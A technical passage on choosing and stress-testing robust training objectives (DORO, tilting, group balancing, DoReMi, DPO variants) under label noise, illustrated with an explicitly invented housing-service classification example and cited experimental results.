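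Someone with a few clean labels can measure how much accuracy is lost by using noisy validation labels to decide when to stop training. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) compares a model's test accuracy at the epoch those noisy labels favour with its accuracy at the best epoch. A large gap means the noisy labels are a poor guide to when to stop.

### DORO's settings on CelebA

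Zhai and colleagues tested how DORO's two settings, alpha and the trimmed fraction, affect worst-group accuracy on CelebA. They first held alpha at 0.2 and varied the trimmed fraction. As it increased, worst-group accuracy rose and then fell, peaking at 0.5% trimmed, or two images per batch of 400, for both the CVaR and chi-squared versions.

They conjecture that about 0.5% of CelebA is noise and that the best fraction to trim should be close to the true noise rate. But they did not check the labels, and comparing results across trimmed fractions can't replace an audit. Trimming can remove valid hard examples as well as wrong labels, so the best fraction can differ from the noise rate. On COMPAS, they trimmed 20% based on a grid search, although nobody had shown that a fifth of the records were wrong.

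The second sweep kept trimming at 1% and varied alpha. Both versions did best at alpha = 0.25, and worst-group accuracy dropped at 0.3. Blond men, the smallest group, make up only about 0.8% of the training images. The best alpha was therefore roughly 30 times that group's share, whereas the theory sets alpha equal to it.

One likely reason is that such a small alpha leaves very little data to learn from. At 0.8%, CVaR would train on about three images in each batch of 400. If 0.5% of all labels were wrong and had the highest losses, untrimmed CVaR would also give them more than 60% of its weight, compared with 2% at alpha = 0.25. The minority share is therefore a poor default for alpha, and a grid should include much larger values. Small changes in alpha can matter a great deal, as when plain CVaR's worst-group accuracy fell from 66.4% at alpha = 0.1 to 49.9% at alpha = 0.2.

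### Selection without group labels

All of those results depended on knowing the groups in the validation set. Zhai and colleagues also tested three rules for choosing the epoch without group labels: highest average accuracy, lowest CVaR loss and lowest trimmed CVaR loss. The table shows worst-group test accuracy on CelebA. All methods except ERM used alpha = 0.2, and the DORO versions trimmed 0.5%.

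| Training method | Groups known | Average accuracy | CVaR loss | Trimmed CVaR loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.9 | 45.8 | 44.8 | 44.5 |
| CVaR | 49.9 | 39.3 | 38.7 | 38.8 |
| CVaR with DORO | 72.2 | 45.4 | 39.8 | 41.3 |
| Chi-squared DRO | 63.4 | 20.7 | 21.4 | 25.5 |
| Chi-squared with DORO | 65.4 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 23.6 |

When validation used known groups, CVaR with DORO beat ERM by 18 points. Under every other selection rule, ERM scored highest, although its lead under average accuracy was too small to be meaningful. Someone who adopted DORO for its published accuracy but had no group labels for validation would probably have gained nothing.

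Zhai and colleagues called the problem open in 2021, and it has no fully general solution. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024) points out that any model that makes mistakes has a worst-group accuracy of zero under some choice of groups, such as one in which a group consists of all its mistakes. A useful selection rule therefore has to assume something about which groups matter.

Later work has made progress by adding such assumptions. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) infers groups from the validation data and uses performance on the worst inferred group to decide when to stop training. It reports that many rival methods did worse than ERM on CelebA when they had to select models by average accuracy. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) also tunes on inferred groups. Worst-group accuracy differed between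 its best and worst settings by about 10 points on the bird images, 16 on CelebA and 25 on a dataset of cars in urban and rural scenes.

Other methods depend less on the selection rule. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (2024) proposes measuring this dependence by the "price of unawareness", which is the worst-group accuracy of the model chosen with group labels divided by that of the model chosen on average accuracy. In Zhai and colleagues' results, this ratio is 1.2 for ERM, 1.6 for CVaR with DORO and 3.1 for chi-squared DRO. For POTER on the bird images, Jo and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 90.9% with the usual selection and 89.3% with selection on average accuracy, a ratio of about 1.02.

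POTER normally uses group labels to build its clean reference set, though, so much of the need for these labels shifts from selection to training. The set can be small, since about 60 examples were enough for 89.8% accuracy. Correct labels matter more than size, because accuracy fell to 82.5% when 30% of the labels were wrong.

Comparisons of methods can obscure the need for group labels in validation. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) used group labels to choose every method's final model, including for methods that train without them. Without group labels for validation, accuracy is likely to be lower than such comparisons show.

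### Where clean labels help most

Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, use a small set with known groups to set the training weights as well as to choose the model. Their method works as follows:

1. Set aside 10% of the training data and train a network on the rest with ERM.
2. Split the original validation set in half. One half, the target set, guides the weights, and the other half selects the model.
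3. Retrain the network's last layer on the 10%, starting with equal weights.
4. Estimate how a small increase in each example's weight would change the loss of each group in the target set.
5. Raise the weights of examples that would help the groups with high losses, lower those of examples that would hurt them, and retrain the last layer.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for 50 to 100 rounds, and keep the round with the lowest worst-group loss on the other half.

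As with POTER, a mislabelled example gains no weight from its high loss. Qiao and colleagues tested this by flipping up to 40% of the labels in the 10% used for retraining. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, and nearly all the mislabelled minority examples received weights close to zero. They conclude that people with a limited annotation budget should spend more of it on the quality of the target set.

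The experiment only partly supports that advice. It left the target and validation labels unchanged, along with the labels for the other 90% of the training data, from which the network had learned its features. It therefore shows that a good target set can compensate for bad labels in retraining, but not what happens when the target set itself is wrong. The method would then favour examples that match the target set's errors, and POTER's eight-point loss with a noisy reference set suggests that the damage could be substantial.

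Qiao and colleagues also found that the target set used to fit the weights is not reliable for evaluating the model. The weights can overfit to that set even though the model never trains directly on it, and worst-group accuracy on the set then overstates performance on new data.

### How many examples each group needs

Even perfectly labelled validation data can mislead if a group is small. Suppose a model gets 40 of a group's 50 examples right. Its measured accuracy is 80%, and the formula for audit samples gives a margin of error of 11 points, so its true accuracy could be between about 69% and 91%. A second model that scores 84% got only two more examples right, which is no reason to prefer it.

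Label noise increases the number of examples a group needs for a given margin of error. The table shows approximate numbers for an assumed true accuracy of 80%. The last column uses the correction above, treating the noise rate as known exactly.

| Margin of error | Clean labels | 20% random noise, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 60 | 230 |
| 5 points | 250 | 930 |
| 3 points | 680 | 2,600 |

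At this noise rate, one checked label is as useful as nearly four unchecked ones, so checking the labels in a small group is often cheaper than collecting enough noisy ones. Checking also works when the errors are biased.

Measured worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low, because it is the lowest of several noisy estimates. If a model is 80% accurate on each of four groups of 50, its measured worst-group accuracy will average about 74%, and with 16 such groups it will average about 70%. The group that looks worst will often be the one with the unluckiest sample, and selecting models by worst-group accuracy will favor whichever model happens to do well on that sample.

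Experiments confirm that this can make selection on the worst group backfire. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) tunes several methods for data with many groups, once on total loss and once on worst-group loss. With 26,000 training points per run, tuning on worst-group loss improved the worst group. With 260, it was unreliable and could leave the worst group with a higher loss than tuning on total loss did. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) reports that, as the number of groups grew, selecting on the average of the three worst groups gave better worst-group test accuracy than selecting on the single worst group.

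For groups with fewer than about 100 checked examples, it is safer to try a few widely spaced settings than a fine grid, and to choose between them by their average score across several weak groups. If several settings score within the margin of error of the best, the one closest to ERM is a sensible choice, since it gives the least extra weight to any errors that remain.

The score used to select a model should not also be used to estimate how good it is. If 21 settings all had a true accuracy of 80% on a group of 50 validation examples, and their measurement errors were independent, the best would score about 90% by luck. In practice the inflation is smaller because the models share the same validation examples, but it doesn't disappear. The project needs a separate final test set, with independently checked labels and enough examples from every group that matters. This set should be used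 only to score the finished model and the ERM model it would replace, not to choose the objective, the settings or the stopping time.

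## Tests to run before trusting the tuned objective

The best setting tried during tuning may still be no better than ERM, or its gain may come from luck or from label errors that the validation data share. Six tests can catch most of these problems. Researchers have published versions of all six, but the suggestion to reverse the sign of the tilt, the pass marks and the monitoring plan below are based on reasoning rather than experiments.

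An invented example shows how the tests work together. A housing advice service wants a model to sort messages into urgent and not urgent. It has 20,000 training messages: 17,000 typed by fluent writers, 2,000 transcribed from phone calls, and 1,000 typed by people writing in a second language. An audit estimates that 3%, 4% and 9% of the labels in these groups are wrong, or 3.4% overall. The team has tuned a tilted objective on individual messages and chosen t = 1. It also has 400 messages from each group with independently checked labels that were not used in tuning, plus a final test set that it will not use until the end. Before running any test, the team writes down what counts as a pass.

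### Comparison with ERM and group balancing

A complicated objective isn't worth its risks if a simple one does as well. The simple ones to try are ERM and group balancing. Group balancing either gives every group the same total weight or discards examples until all groups are the same size. Each method should get the same number of tuning trials and at least five runs with different random seeds, and be scored against clean labels.

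Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues made such a comparison in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021). They tried 50 random combinations of settings for every method, ran each combination five times, and chose all the models, including ERM's, by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The figures are worst-group accuracy on test data.

| Method | Birds | Faces | MultiNLI | Comments | Average |
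|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| *Just Train Twice* | 85.6 | 75.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Weights by group size | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Groups cut to equal size | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

ERM's 79.7% on the face dataset is far above the 47% to 54% in the studies described earlier. In *Bitrate-Constrained DRO*, *Just Train Twice* led ERM by 34 points on this dataset. Here it trailed ERM by four points, well within the variation between runs. Much of a method's published advantage can therefore come from a poorly tuned ERM. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) likewise warns that it is often unclear how much of a method's worst-group accuracy comes from the details of ordinary finetuning.

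Cutting the groups to equal size gave the best result on the bird dataset, although it left only 224 of the 4,795 training images. Training was also about seven times faster than with group DRO. But with so few images, a few wrong labels in the smallest group would have a large effect.

The margin of error for a comparison is smaller when both models are scored on the same examples. If they disagree on a share d of n examples and their accuracies differ by D, the margin is approximately

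1.96 × √( (d − D²) ÷ n )

With 400 messages, 12% disagreement and a difference of 4 points, the 95% margin of error is 3.4 points, so the housing team requires a gain of at least 4 points over ERM in the worst group. The team's invented results below are averaged over five seeds.

| Accuracy on checked labels | Typed | Phone | Second-language |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93% | 86% | 74% |
| Group balancing (equal total weights) | 92% | 86% | 80% |
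| Tilt, t = 1 | 91% | 82% | 81% |

Tilting passes the test against ERM with a 7-point gain, but its one-point lead over group balancing isn't evidence that it is the better method. The comparison also doesn't show why either method helped, or whether the gain would hold on a noisier batch of data.

### The most heavily weighted examples

Relabelling the 200 or so most heavily weighted training examples can show whether an objective emphasises neglected examples or errors. Reviewers sort these examples, as in the audit, into wrong, ambiguous, and valid but rare. They should do this with weights from early in training, before the network has memorised its wrong labels, and again with weights from the chosen checkpoint. For a two-stage method, they should check a random sample of the error set instead.

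Qiao and colleagues looked at the five bird images their method weighted most heavily. All five showed a bird on the "wrong" background. One had a background that mixed land and water, and its group was mislabeled, so the method had found a useful example that would have been missed using the annotations alone. They report that the most heavily weighted images tended to be the same from run to run. If these images change completely with the random seed, the weights probably reflect chance.

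When the groups are known, an easier check needs no relabelling. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* takes the tenth of the data with the highest weights after each epoch and measures its precision, the share that belongs to a minority group, and its recall, the share of all minority examples it contains. If precision is no higher than the minority's share of the data, the objective finds minority examples no better than random selection would. High precision is a good sign only if the minority examples are labelled correctly.

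A second number, the effective sample size, measures how concentrated the weights are. For weights that sum to 1, it is

effective sample size = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

*balance* (2023), a paper on software for weighting survey samples, explains why by comparing variances. If every observation has variance σ², a weighted mean has variance σ² × Σw², and a plain mean of m observations has variance σ²/m. These are equal when m = 1/Σw².

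Suppose 50 of 1,000 examples are mislabelled and together carry 48.9% of the weight, as in the earlier calculation with t = 1. If the weight is even within each set, the sum of squared weights is 0.489²/50 + 0.511²/950, or 0.00506. The effective sample size is therefore about 198, so the weighted average is about as unstable as a plain average of 198 examples. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) connects effective sample size to a bound on how well a model trained on reweighted data generalises.

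The formula for effective sample size assumes that the weights are fixed in advance and that all observations are equally variable. Weights that depend on the loss violate the first assumption and probably the second. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) compares three sets of weights with the same effective sample size. The variance of the prediction intervals' coverage matched the formula for one set, was 12% higher for another and 27% lower for the third. It was higher when the weight fell on large scores, which usually belong to badly predicted examples. Positive tilt also favours these examples, so its effective sample size may be too high.

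The effective sample size also doesn't show which examples carry the weight. In the housing data, it is similar for tilting (4,600) and group balancing (5,800), which gives each group a third of the weight. But wrong labels carry about 5% of the weight under group balancing, while under tilting, 116 of the 200 most heavily weighted messages have wrong labels. The team had set a limit of 40, so tilting fails the test.

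### Added label noise

An objective that amplifies errors should lose more accuracy than ERM when more labels are wrong. To test this, the team flips a further 5%, 10% and 20% of the training labels, first at random across the dataset and then only within the smallest group, and retrains every method each time. It leaves the checked labels unchanged. If errors may run in one direction, a third version of the test should flip labels only from urgent to not urgent.

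Added flips sometimes undo existing errors. With two classes, an existing noise rate n and a further share f flipped at random, the total is

n + f × (1 − 2n)

For the housing data, flipping 10% raises the overall rate from 3.4% to 12.7%. The table shows invented accuracy on second-language messages.

| Where labels are flipped | Method | None | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All groups | ERM | 74 | 73 | 71 | 67 |
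| All groups | Group balancing | 80 | 79 | 77 | 72 |
| All groups | Tilt | 81 | 77 | 69 | 58 |
| Second-language only | ERM | 74 | 74 | 73 | 71 |
| Second-language only | Group balancing | 80 | 79 | 76 | 70 |
| Second-language only | Tilt | 81 | 79 | 76 | 70 |

With 10% of all labels flipped, tilting loses 12 points and ERM loses 3. The 9-point difference exceeds the 5 points the team had allowed, so tilting fails again. Tilting also drops below ERM between 5% and 10% flipped labels, which would be a concern even if the current labels were good, because the next batch might be worse. Group balancing holds up well against scattered errors. It falls slightly below ERM only when 20% of second-language labels are flipped, which makes about a quarter of that group's labels wrong.

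*On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (Sharma, Deshpande and Shah, 2023) is the closest published equivalent for fairness methods. They changed up to 90% of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative, in steps of ten percentage points, and left the test data unchanged. In separate trials, they removed some of the group's examples. Many of the methods went from being fairer than plain logistic regression to less fair and less accurate. Three stayed stable: fixed weights by group and label, Jiang and Nachum's reweighting, and exponentiated gradient, which enforces a constraint by repeatedly adjusting weights.

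The researchers' plots compare fairness methods trained on damaged data with logistic regression trained on *undamaged* data, which makes amplification look larger than it is. But they also trained logistic regression on the damaged data, and report that it stayed relatively stable and was often fairer than many of the fairness methods.

Scoring a method on labels that contain the same bias added for the test can reverse the result. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, give an example in which a fairness method seemed to help more as they removed more examples from one group, but brought no significant improvement when scored on the original data. They recommend such tests mainly for synthetic data, because on real data the tester has to assume that added errors behave like the errors already there. Testing with randomly flipped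 labels, for instance, shows little about how an objective responds to reviewers who misjudge a particular kind of message.

### Correcting suspected errors

This test removes errors rather than adding them. Reviewers check the labels flagged in the audit and either correct the ones they judge wrong or remove those examples. The team then retrains each method with the same settings and seeds. If the results change a lot, the earlier ones depended on those labels. If the team removes examples, it should also run a control that removes the same number at random, since training on less data can itself change accuracy.

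Li, Fan and colleagues followed this procedure with ordinary training on 22 combinations of image dataset, noise and network. They removed the examples that their gradient test flagged, without human review. Accuracy rose in all 22 cases, by 11.6 points on average and by up to 47. Removing the same number of random examples changed accuracy by less than 2 points. When the labels were clean, the test flagged at most 1.2% of examples, and removing those changed accuracy by no more than 0.13 points.

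The method used to choose suspect examples affects accuracy after they are removed. In 11 of these cases, Li, Fan and colleagues also tried removing the same number of examples with the highest loss under the finished model. Accuracy then averaged 85.8%, compared with 90.2% when they used their gradient test and 90.3% when they used confident learning. About a quarter of the high-loss examples removed had correct labels, compared with 6% of those removed by the gradient test. They measured average accuracy, so anyone concerned about small groups would need to compare each group's accuracy before and after removal.

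The housing team's reviewers reject 560 labels, which is most of the estimated 680 errors, and correct them.

| Accuracy after correction (change) | Typed | Phone | Second-language |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94% (+1) | 87% (+1) | 76% (+2) |
| Group balancing | 93% (+1) | 87% (+1) | 84% (+4) |
| Tilt, t = 1 | 92% (+1) | 86% (+4) | 85% (+4) |

The phone group did 4 points worse with tilting than with ERM, and correcting fewer than 3% of the labels removes most of that loss. Both reweighted methods change by more than the team's limit of 3 points in at least one group, so neither should be used with the original labels.

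A large change doesn't always prove that labels were wrong. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) gives a method for finding the small share of a dataset, such as 0.1%, whose removal would change a conclusion most. In the housing data that would be 20 messages, and a result that depends on so few is fragile even if they are all labeled correctly. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) examines cases where fast approximations to this search fail, so retraining without the suspected examples is safer than relying on an estimate.

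The test misses errors that nobody flagged, and it needs evaluation labels that people have corrected. *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023) had no clean test labels for its standard datasets and also used a correction algorithm on the test data. The paper cautions that such results need careful interpretation. If the same algorithm corrects both the training and test labels, a model can score well by reproducing the algorithm's mistakes.

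### Settings on either side of the chosen one

A real improvement should not depend on one exact value of a setting, so the team retrains at half and double the chosen value, and at a few values further away. This test is most informative for methods whose main setting acts indirectly, such as the length of the first training stage in *Just Train Twice*. On the bird images, the paper reports high worst-group accuracy when that stage lasts between 40 and 60 epochs, and a drop when it is much shorter or longer.

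For tilting, it is also worth trying the opposite sign. When t is small, the tilted loss is approximately

average loss + (t/2) × variance of the losses

so a small positive t penalises differences between losses and a small negative t rewards them. Near t = 0, the two should therefore move the model in roughly opposite directions. If the worst group improves with positive t and gets worse with negative t, the high-loss examples probably include ones the model needs to learn from. If the reverse happens, they are probably mostly errors. If t = 0.1 and t = −0.1 both seem to beat ERM, the likeliest explanation is random variation between runs.

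| Tilt t | −1 | −0.5 | 0 (ERM) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-language accuracy, original labels | 69% | 72% | 74% | 79% | 81% | 73% | 60% |

In the invented results, the sign is right, but the useful range of t is narrow. Doubling t from 1 to 2 eliminates the gain, and a change in the scale of the losses could do the same even with t fixed. Tilting fails the test because the team had required at least half of the gain to remain both when t was halved and when it was doubled.

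The same error in the evaluation labels can benefit every setting, so good results across a broad range of settings do not prove that the objective is good. The approximation is less reliable for neural networks, where a small change in the objective can produce a quite different model.

### Stability and losses in other groups

The last test tracks each group's accuracy over the final checkpoints and compares it with the same group's accuracy under ERM. This can reveal a model that scored well at only one checkpoint by chance, or one that raised one group's accuracy by lowering another's.

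Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained small networks 50 times under identical settings. Overall performance barely changed, but the gap between groups varied widely. Most of this variation came from the order in which the network saw the training examples, and most of it disappeared when they fixed the order and changed only the starting parameters. The examples seen most recently had the greatest effect on the gap, so it could change sharply between consecutive epochs. They could control the gap by choosing the data order for a single epoch, with little effect on overall performance.

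Ganesh and colleagues propose estimating the spread across many runs from the spread across epochs in a single run, which takes less compute. They measured this spread from epoch 100 to epoch 300, after overall performance had levelled off. A reweighted model that needs early stopping may never level off, in which case part of its spread would reflect learning. Such a model still needs to be trained with several seeds. In either case, the rule for picking the checkpoint should be fixed beforehand.

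A shrinking gap between groups can hide harm. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) uses the term "levelling down" for reaching equality by making better-off groups worse off. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) compares two models, one with true-positive rates of 0.50 for the worst-off group and 0.60 for the best-off, the other with rates of 0.65 and 0.95. A measure based only on the ratio between groups rates the first model as fairer, although the second is better for both groups. The report therefore has to give each group's accuracy under both the tuned objective and ERM.

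In the housing data, second-language accuracy under tilting has a standard deviation of 5 points over the last ten checkpoints, above the limit of 3. The standard deviation is 1.5 points for ERM and 2 for group balancing. Tilting also lowers the phone group's accuracy by 4 points, above the limit of 2. Neither test covers groups that nobody recorded, such as people who write in dialect.

### Rules and a decision

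The team wrote three rules before it saw any results:

- **Accept** an objective that passes all six tests, then open the final test set once. If two objectives are within the margin of error, choose the simpler one.
- **Return to the data** if wrong labels dominate the heaviest examples, or if correcting labels changes the results by more than the limit. Correct the labels and repeat the tests, at most once, because repeated use of the same 1,200 checked messages would gradually turn them into tuning data.
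- **Reject** an objective that doesn't beat ERM, or that still fails any test after the labels have been corrected. If nothing passes, use ERM.

Tilting fails five tests, including the two whose failure means the team has to go back to the data. After the 560 corrections, tilting scores 85% on second-language messages and group balancing scores 84%, so the team takes group balancing, the simpler method, through the second round.

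| Test | Pass mark | Tilt, original labels | Group balancing, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over ERM, worst group | At least 4 points | 7: pass | 8: pass |
| Wrong labels among 200 heaviest | At most 40 | 116: fail | 6: pass |
| Effective sample size | At least 2,000 | 4,600: pass | 5,800: pass |
| Extra fall with 10% flipped | At most 5 points | 9: fail | 3: pass |
| Largest change after correcting labels | At most 3 points | 4: fail | 1, after a second review: pass |
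| Gain kept at half and double the setting | At least half | 5 and −1 of 7: fail | 6 and 7 of 8: pass |
| Spread across checkpoints | At most 3 points | 5: fail | 2: pass |
| Largest loss in another group | At most 2 points | 4: fail | 1: pass |

Group balancing gives every second-language message the same weight, the highest in the dataset, so the reviewers checked a random 200 of them. On the final test set, group balancing reaches 83% on second-language messages, compared with 75% for ERM. The team accepts group balancing, trained on the corrected labels.

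The pass marks are judgements, and another project should set its own. A service that can tolerate few missed emergencies might use the true-positive rate instead of accuracy. A project with 100 checked examples per group could not detect a 4-point gain, so it would have to demand a larger gain, check more labels or keep ERM.

### Label bias that passes every test

Suppose staff treat politely worded requests as less urgent, second-language writers tend to word their requests politely, and the people who checked the labels do the same as the staff. A model that learns this habit scores well on the checked labels. The affected messages have low loss, so they get little weight, and reviewers see nothing to correct. Adding noise or changing the tilt does not change the bias in the evaluation. The group-balanced model that the team has just accepted could be missing urgent messages more consistently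 than a model trained with ERM.

A small amount of this bias can overturn a result. When two models disagree on a two-class example, exactly one of them is right, so correcting a wrong test label adds one correct answer to one model's total and removes one from the other's. If a share s of a group's test labels is wrong, the true difference in accuracy between the models can therefore differ from the measured one by up to 2s. Group balancing's measured gain of 8 points could disappear if 4% of the labels were wrong, provided that the models disagreed on all of those examples and the wrong labels all favoured group balancing.

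In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) developed this kind of sensitivity analysis for tools that are meant to predict reoffending but are trained on arrest data. On two real datasets, they found that even small biases in the labels could call a conclusion about fairness into question. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) offers a sensitivity analysis based on causal models that also covers selection bias, the distortion caused by how people enter the dataset.

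A sensitivity analysis shows how much bias would change the decision, but not how much bias there is. Measuring the bias requires labels obtained in a different way. *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions* (2022) recommends stress tests on examples labelled by a different mechanism, including labels that would be too expensive to collect for the whole training set. The housing service could follow up a few hundred people chosen at random, regardless of the model's predictions, and record who had lost their home or received an eviction notice within a month.

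### Monitoring after release

The test results apply only to the data the team had at the time. New annotators, a new message form or a change in who writes in can alter the noise rate and loss scale the team tuned the objective for.

Each month, the service should have people label a random sample from every group without seeing the model's predictions. Staff who see a prediction first may copy it, and the next training set would then contain the model's mistakes as labels. The sample must include messages the model classified as not urgent, because otherwise nobody may discover the emergencies it missed. With 100 messages per group and an accuracy of 83%, the margin of error is about 7 points, so a single bad month is weak evidence. Pooling four months of samples reduces the margin to just under 4 points.

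Keeping the ERM model running in the background on the same messages helps explain a drop in performance. If both models get worse, the messages have probably changed or become harder. If only the reweighted model gets worse, its objective is the first thing to examine. The service should also record each group's share of messages and of urgent predictions, and how often people successfully challenge a decision.

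A team can use real outcomes that arrive later to check the annotators as well as the model. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), a paper on fairness in production systems, adapts signal detection theory from psychology to do this. The theory separates how well people distinguish two kinds of case from how readily they give one of the answers. For example, annotators might recognise emergencies equally well in two groups but require stronger evidence from one group before calling a message urgent.

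The triggers for action should be as definite as the original pass marks. The housing service will return to ERM if the model does worse than ERM in the second-language group over any four months. It will audit the labels again if the error rate in any group doubles. It will repeat all six tests whenever it retrains on new data, even if the objective and its settings stay the same.

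## Reweighting in language model training

Developers train a language model in stages, each with its own kind of label. In pretraining, the label at each position in a text is the next token (a word or part of a word). In preference training, it is a person's choice between two answers. In reinforcement learning, it is a reward, often from a program that checks the answer. All three kinds of label can be wrong, and at every stage some methods give extra weight to examples on which the model does poorly.

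### Hard domains and hard tokens

A pretraining corpus mixes domains such as web pages, books, code and scientific papers. If a domain consists largely of random identifiers or badly scanned pages, no model can predict its next tokens well, and its loss stays high no matter how long the model trains. Group DRO on the raw losses would keep giving that domain extra weight, as it does with a group when label errors keep its loss high.

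Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, correct for this by subtracting the loss of a second model:

1. Train a small reference model on the original mixture in the ordinary way.
2. Train another small model, the proxy, with group DRO over the domains. A domain gains weight according to its excess loss, which is the proxy's loss minus the reference model's.
3. Average the domain weights over that training run, and train the large model on text sampled in those proportions.

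Suppose the proxy model has a loss of 6.0 on random identifiers and 3.2 on news, and the reference model has losses of 5.9 and 2.7. Weighting by raw loss would give the identifiers more weight, but weighting by excess loss would give news more, because the excess loss is 0.1 for the identifiers and 0.5 for news.

With proxies of 280 million parameters and a main model of 8 billion, the method raised average accuracy on five tasks by 6.5 points and matched ordinary training in 2.6 times fewer steps. Xie and colleagues did not get the same gains when they used the proxy's loss alone, which favours the hardest domains. This result fits the explanation, but they did not add bad text or measure how much weight unlearnable text received.

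Later tests of DoReMi gave mixed results. In *Aioli* (2024), it beat sampling equally from every domain on three of six datasets, by 0.2 to 0.4 points of perplexity (a measure of prediction error), and lost on the other three, by 0.7 to 6.9 points. In *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025), DoReMi had a higher loss than the OLMo models' sampling scheme on four of five benchmarks at each of six compute budgets. *DataFlex* (2026) reports more favourable results for a model with 3 billion parameters, where DoReMi lowered the logarithm of perplexity from 3.409 with the data's natural proportions to 3.358. Accuracy on MMLU, a four-choice exam, rose from 25.2% to 25.6%, both close to the 25% expected from guessing.

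Subtracting a reference loss removes text that no model can learn, but not necessarily text that is false. If thousands of pages repeat one false claim, the reference model learns the claim and has a low loss on it, so the excess loss is high until the proxy learns it too.

In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) apply the same subtraction to individual tokens. They found that 11% of the tokens in a set of mathematical web pages kept a high loss throughout training, and that many tokens whose loss kept fluctuating were noisy. Their reference model learns from curated text, so it serves much like a clean reference set. The main model then trains only on the 60% or 70% of tokens with the highest excess loss. Compared with ordinary training on the same pages, average accuracy on mathematics tests was 16.5 points higher for a model with about 1 billion parameters and 10.4 points higher for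 one with 7 billion. The ordinary models had no access to the curated text, even indirectly, so token selection may not account for the whole gain.

*ESLM* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) retested the method on small models trained from scratch on general text. At 124 million parameters, the models averaged 38.5% accuracy with or without it, and training with it took 12% more compute to reach a target loss. However, *ssToken* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning, describes the improvements from reference models as substantial. The method's benefit may depend both on starting from a pretrained model and on having a narrow subject with good curated text.

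### CVaR on tokens with wrong labels

ESLM selects tokens without a reference model. One version drops the tokens with the lowest loss and trains on the rest, which is a form of CVaR. Bal and colleagues tested ESLM with label noise by replacing 5% or 10% of the next-token labels with random tokens. ESLM still reached the target loss with 5.4% and 5.8% less compute than ordinary training, respectively. The saving was 16% in one test without added noise, so the noise may have removed much of the advantage, but it did not make ESLM worse than ordinary training.

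This is a mild form of CVaR because it keeps 80% to 95% of the tokens. If 10% of labels are wrong and training drops the easiest tenth of the tokens, the share of wrong labels rises only from 10% to 11%. If alpha were 10%, training would keep only the hardest tenth, and wrong labels could take all the weight. The experiment shows that training with mild selection can tolerate random label errors, but it doesn't test strong selection.

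Bal and colleagues also changed only the labels and left the text that the model reads intact. In real text, a wrong token is both a label and part of the context for later predictions. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) compares random and plausible replacements for tokens. Under a model trained on clean text, the random replacements had an average loss of 17.4, the plausible ones 6.6 and the original tokens 4.0. Despite this gap, the two kinds of replacement did similar damage when they served as both label and context, though the plausible ones did less when they served only as labels.

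A token's own loss is therefore a poor measure of the damage the token does as context. Rho-1 can leave a noisy token out of the loss, but the model still receives that token as input when it predicts the following ones.

### Preferences from an unreliable group

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers, and a record of which answer a person preferred. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on such pairs without first building a separate model of people's preferences. For each answer, it takes the logarithm of how much more probable the answer is under the model being trained than under the starting model. The margin is this value for the preferred answer minus the value for the rejected one, multiplied by a constant β. Then

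loss = log( 1 + exp(−margin) )

A margin of 3 gives a loss of 0.05. If the annotator reversed the same choice when recording it, the margin is −3 and the loss is 3.05. A reversed pair therefore has a high loss, just as a mislabelled photograph does.

Two methods move weight in opposite directions. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) favours the group with the highest loss. One version of its objective is

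(1 − χ) × average loss over groups + χ × highest group loss

where χ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the worst-served group counts. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) introduces Dr. DPO, which gives less weight to pairs that the model contradicts. It acts as a negative tilt, and lowering its setting β′ strengthens the effect. The paper describes β′ = 0.5 as a conservative choice that reduces the influence of suspect pairs, and β′ = 2 as one that makes more use of them.

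Suppose group B supplies 10% of the pairs, and a random quarter of its preferences are recorded in reverse. Group A's preferences are recorded accurately, and the model already favors the answer A prefers by a margin of 3 on every pair. The table gives shares of the total weight at that point in training. The first two rows assume that B's members prefer the same answers as A's, and the last two assume that they prefer the opposite.

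| Pairs from group B | DPO | Group-robust, χ = 0.5 | Negative tilt, t = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same taste, recorded correctly | 7.5% | 41% | 7.7% |
| Same taste, recorded wrongly | 2.5% | 14% | under 0.01% |
| Opposite taste, recorded correctly | 7.5% | 41% | 0.02% |
| Opposite taste, recorded wrongly | 2.5% | 14% | 2.7% |

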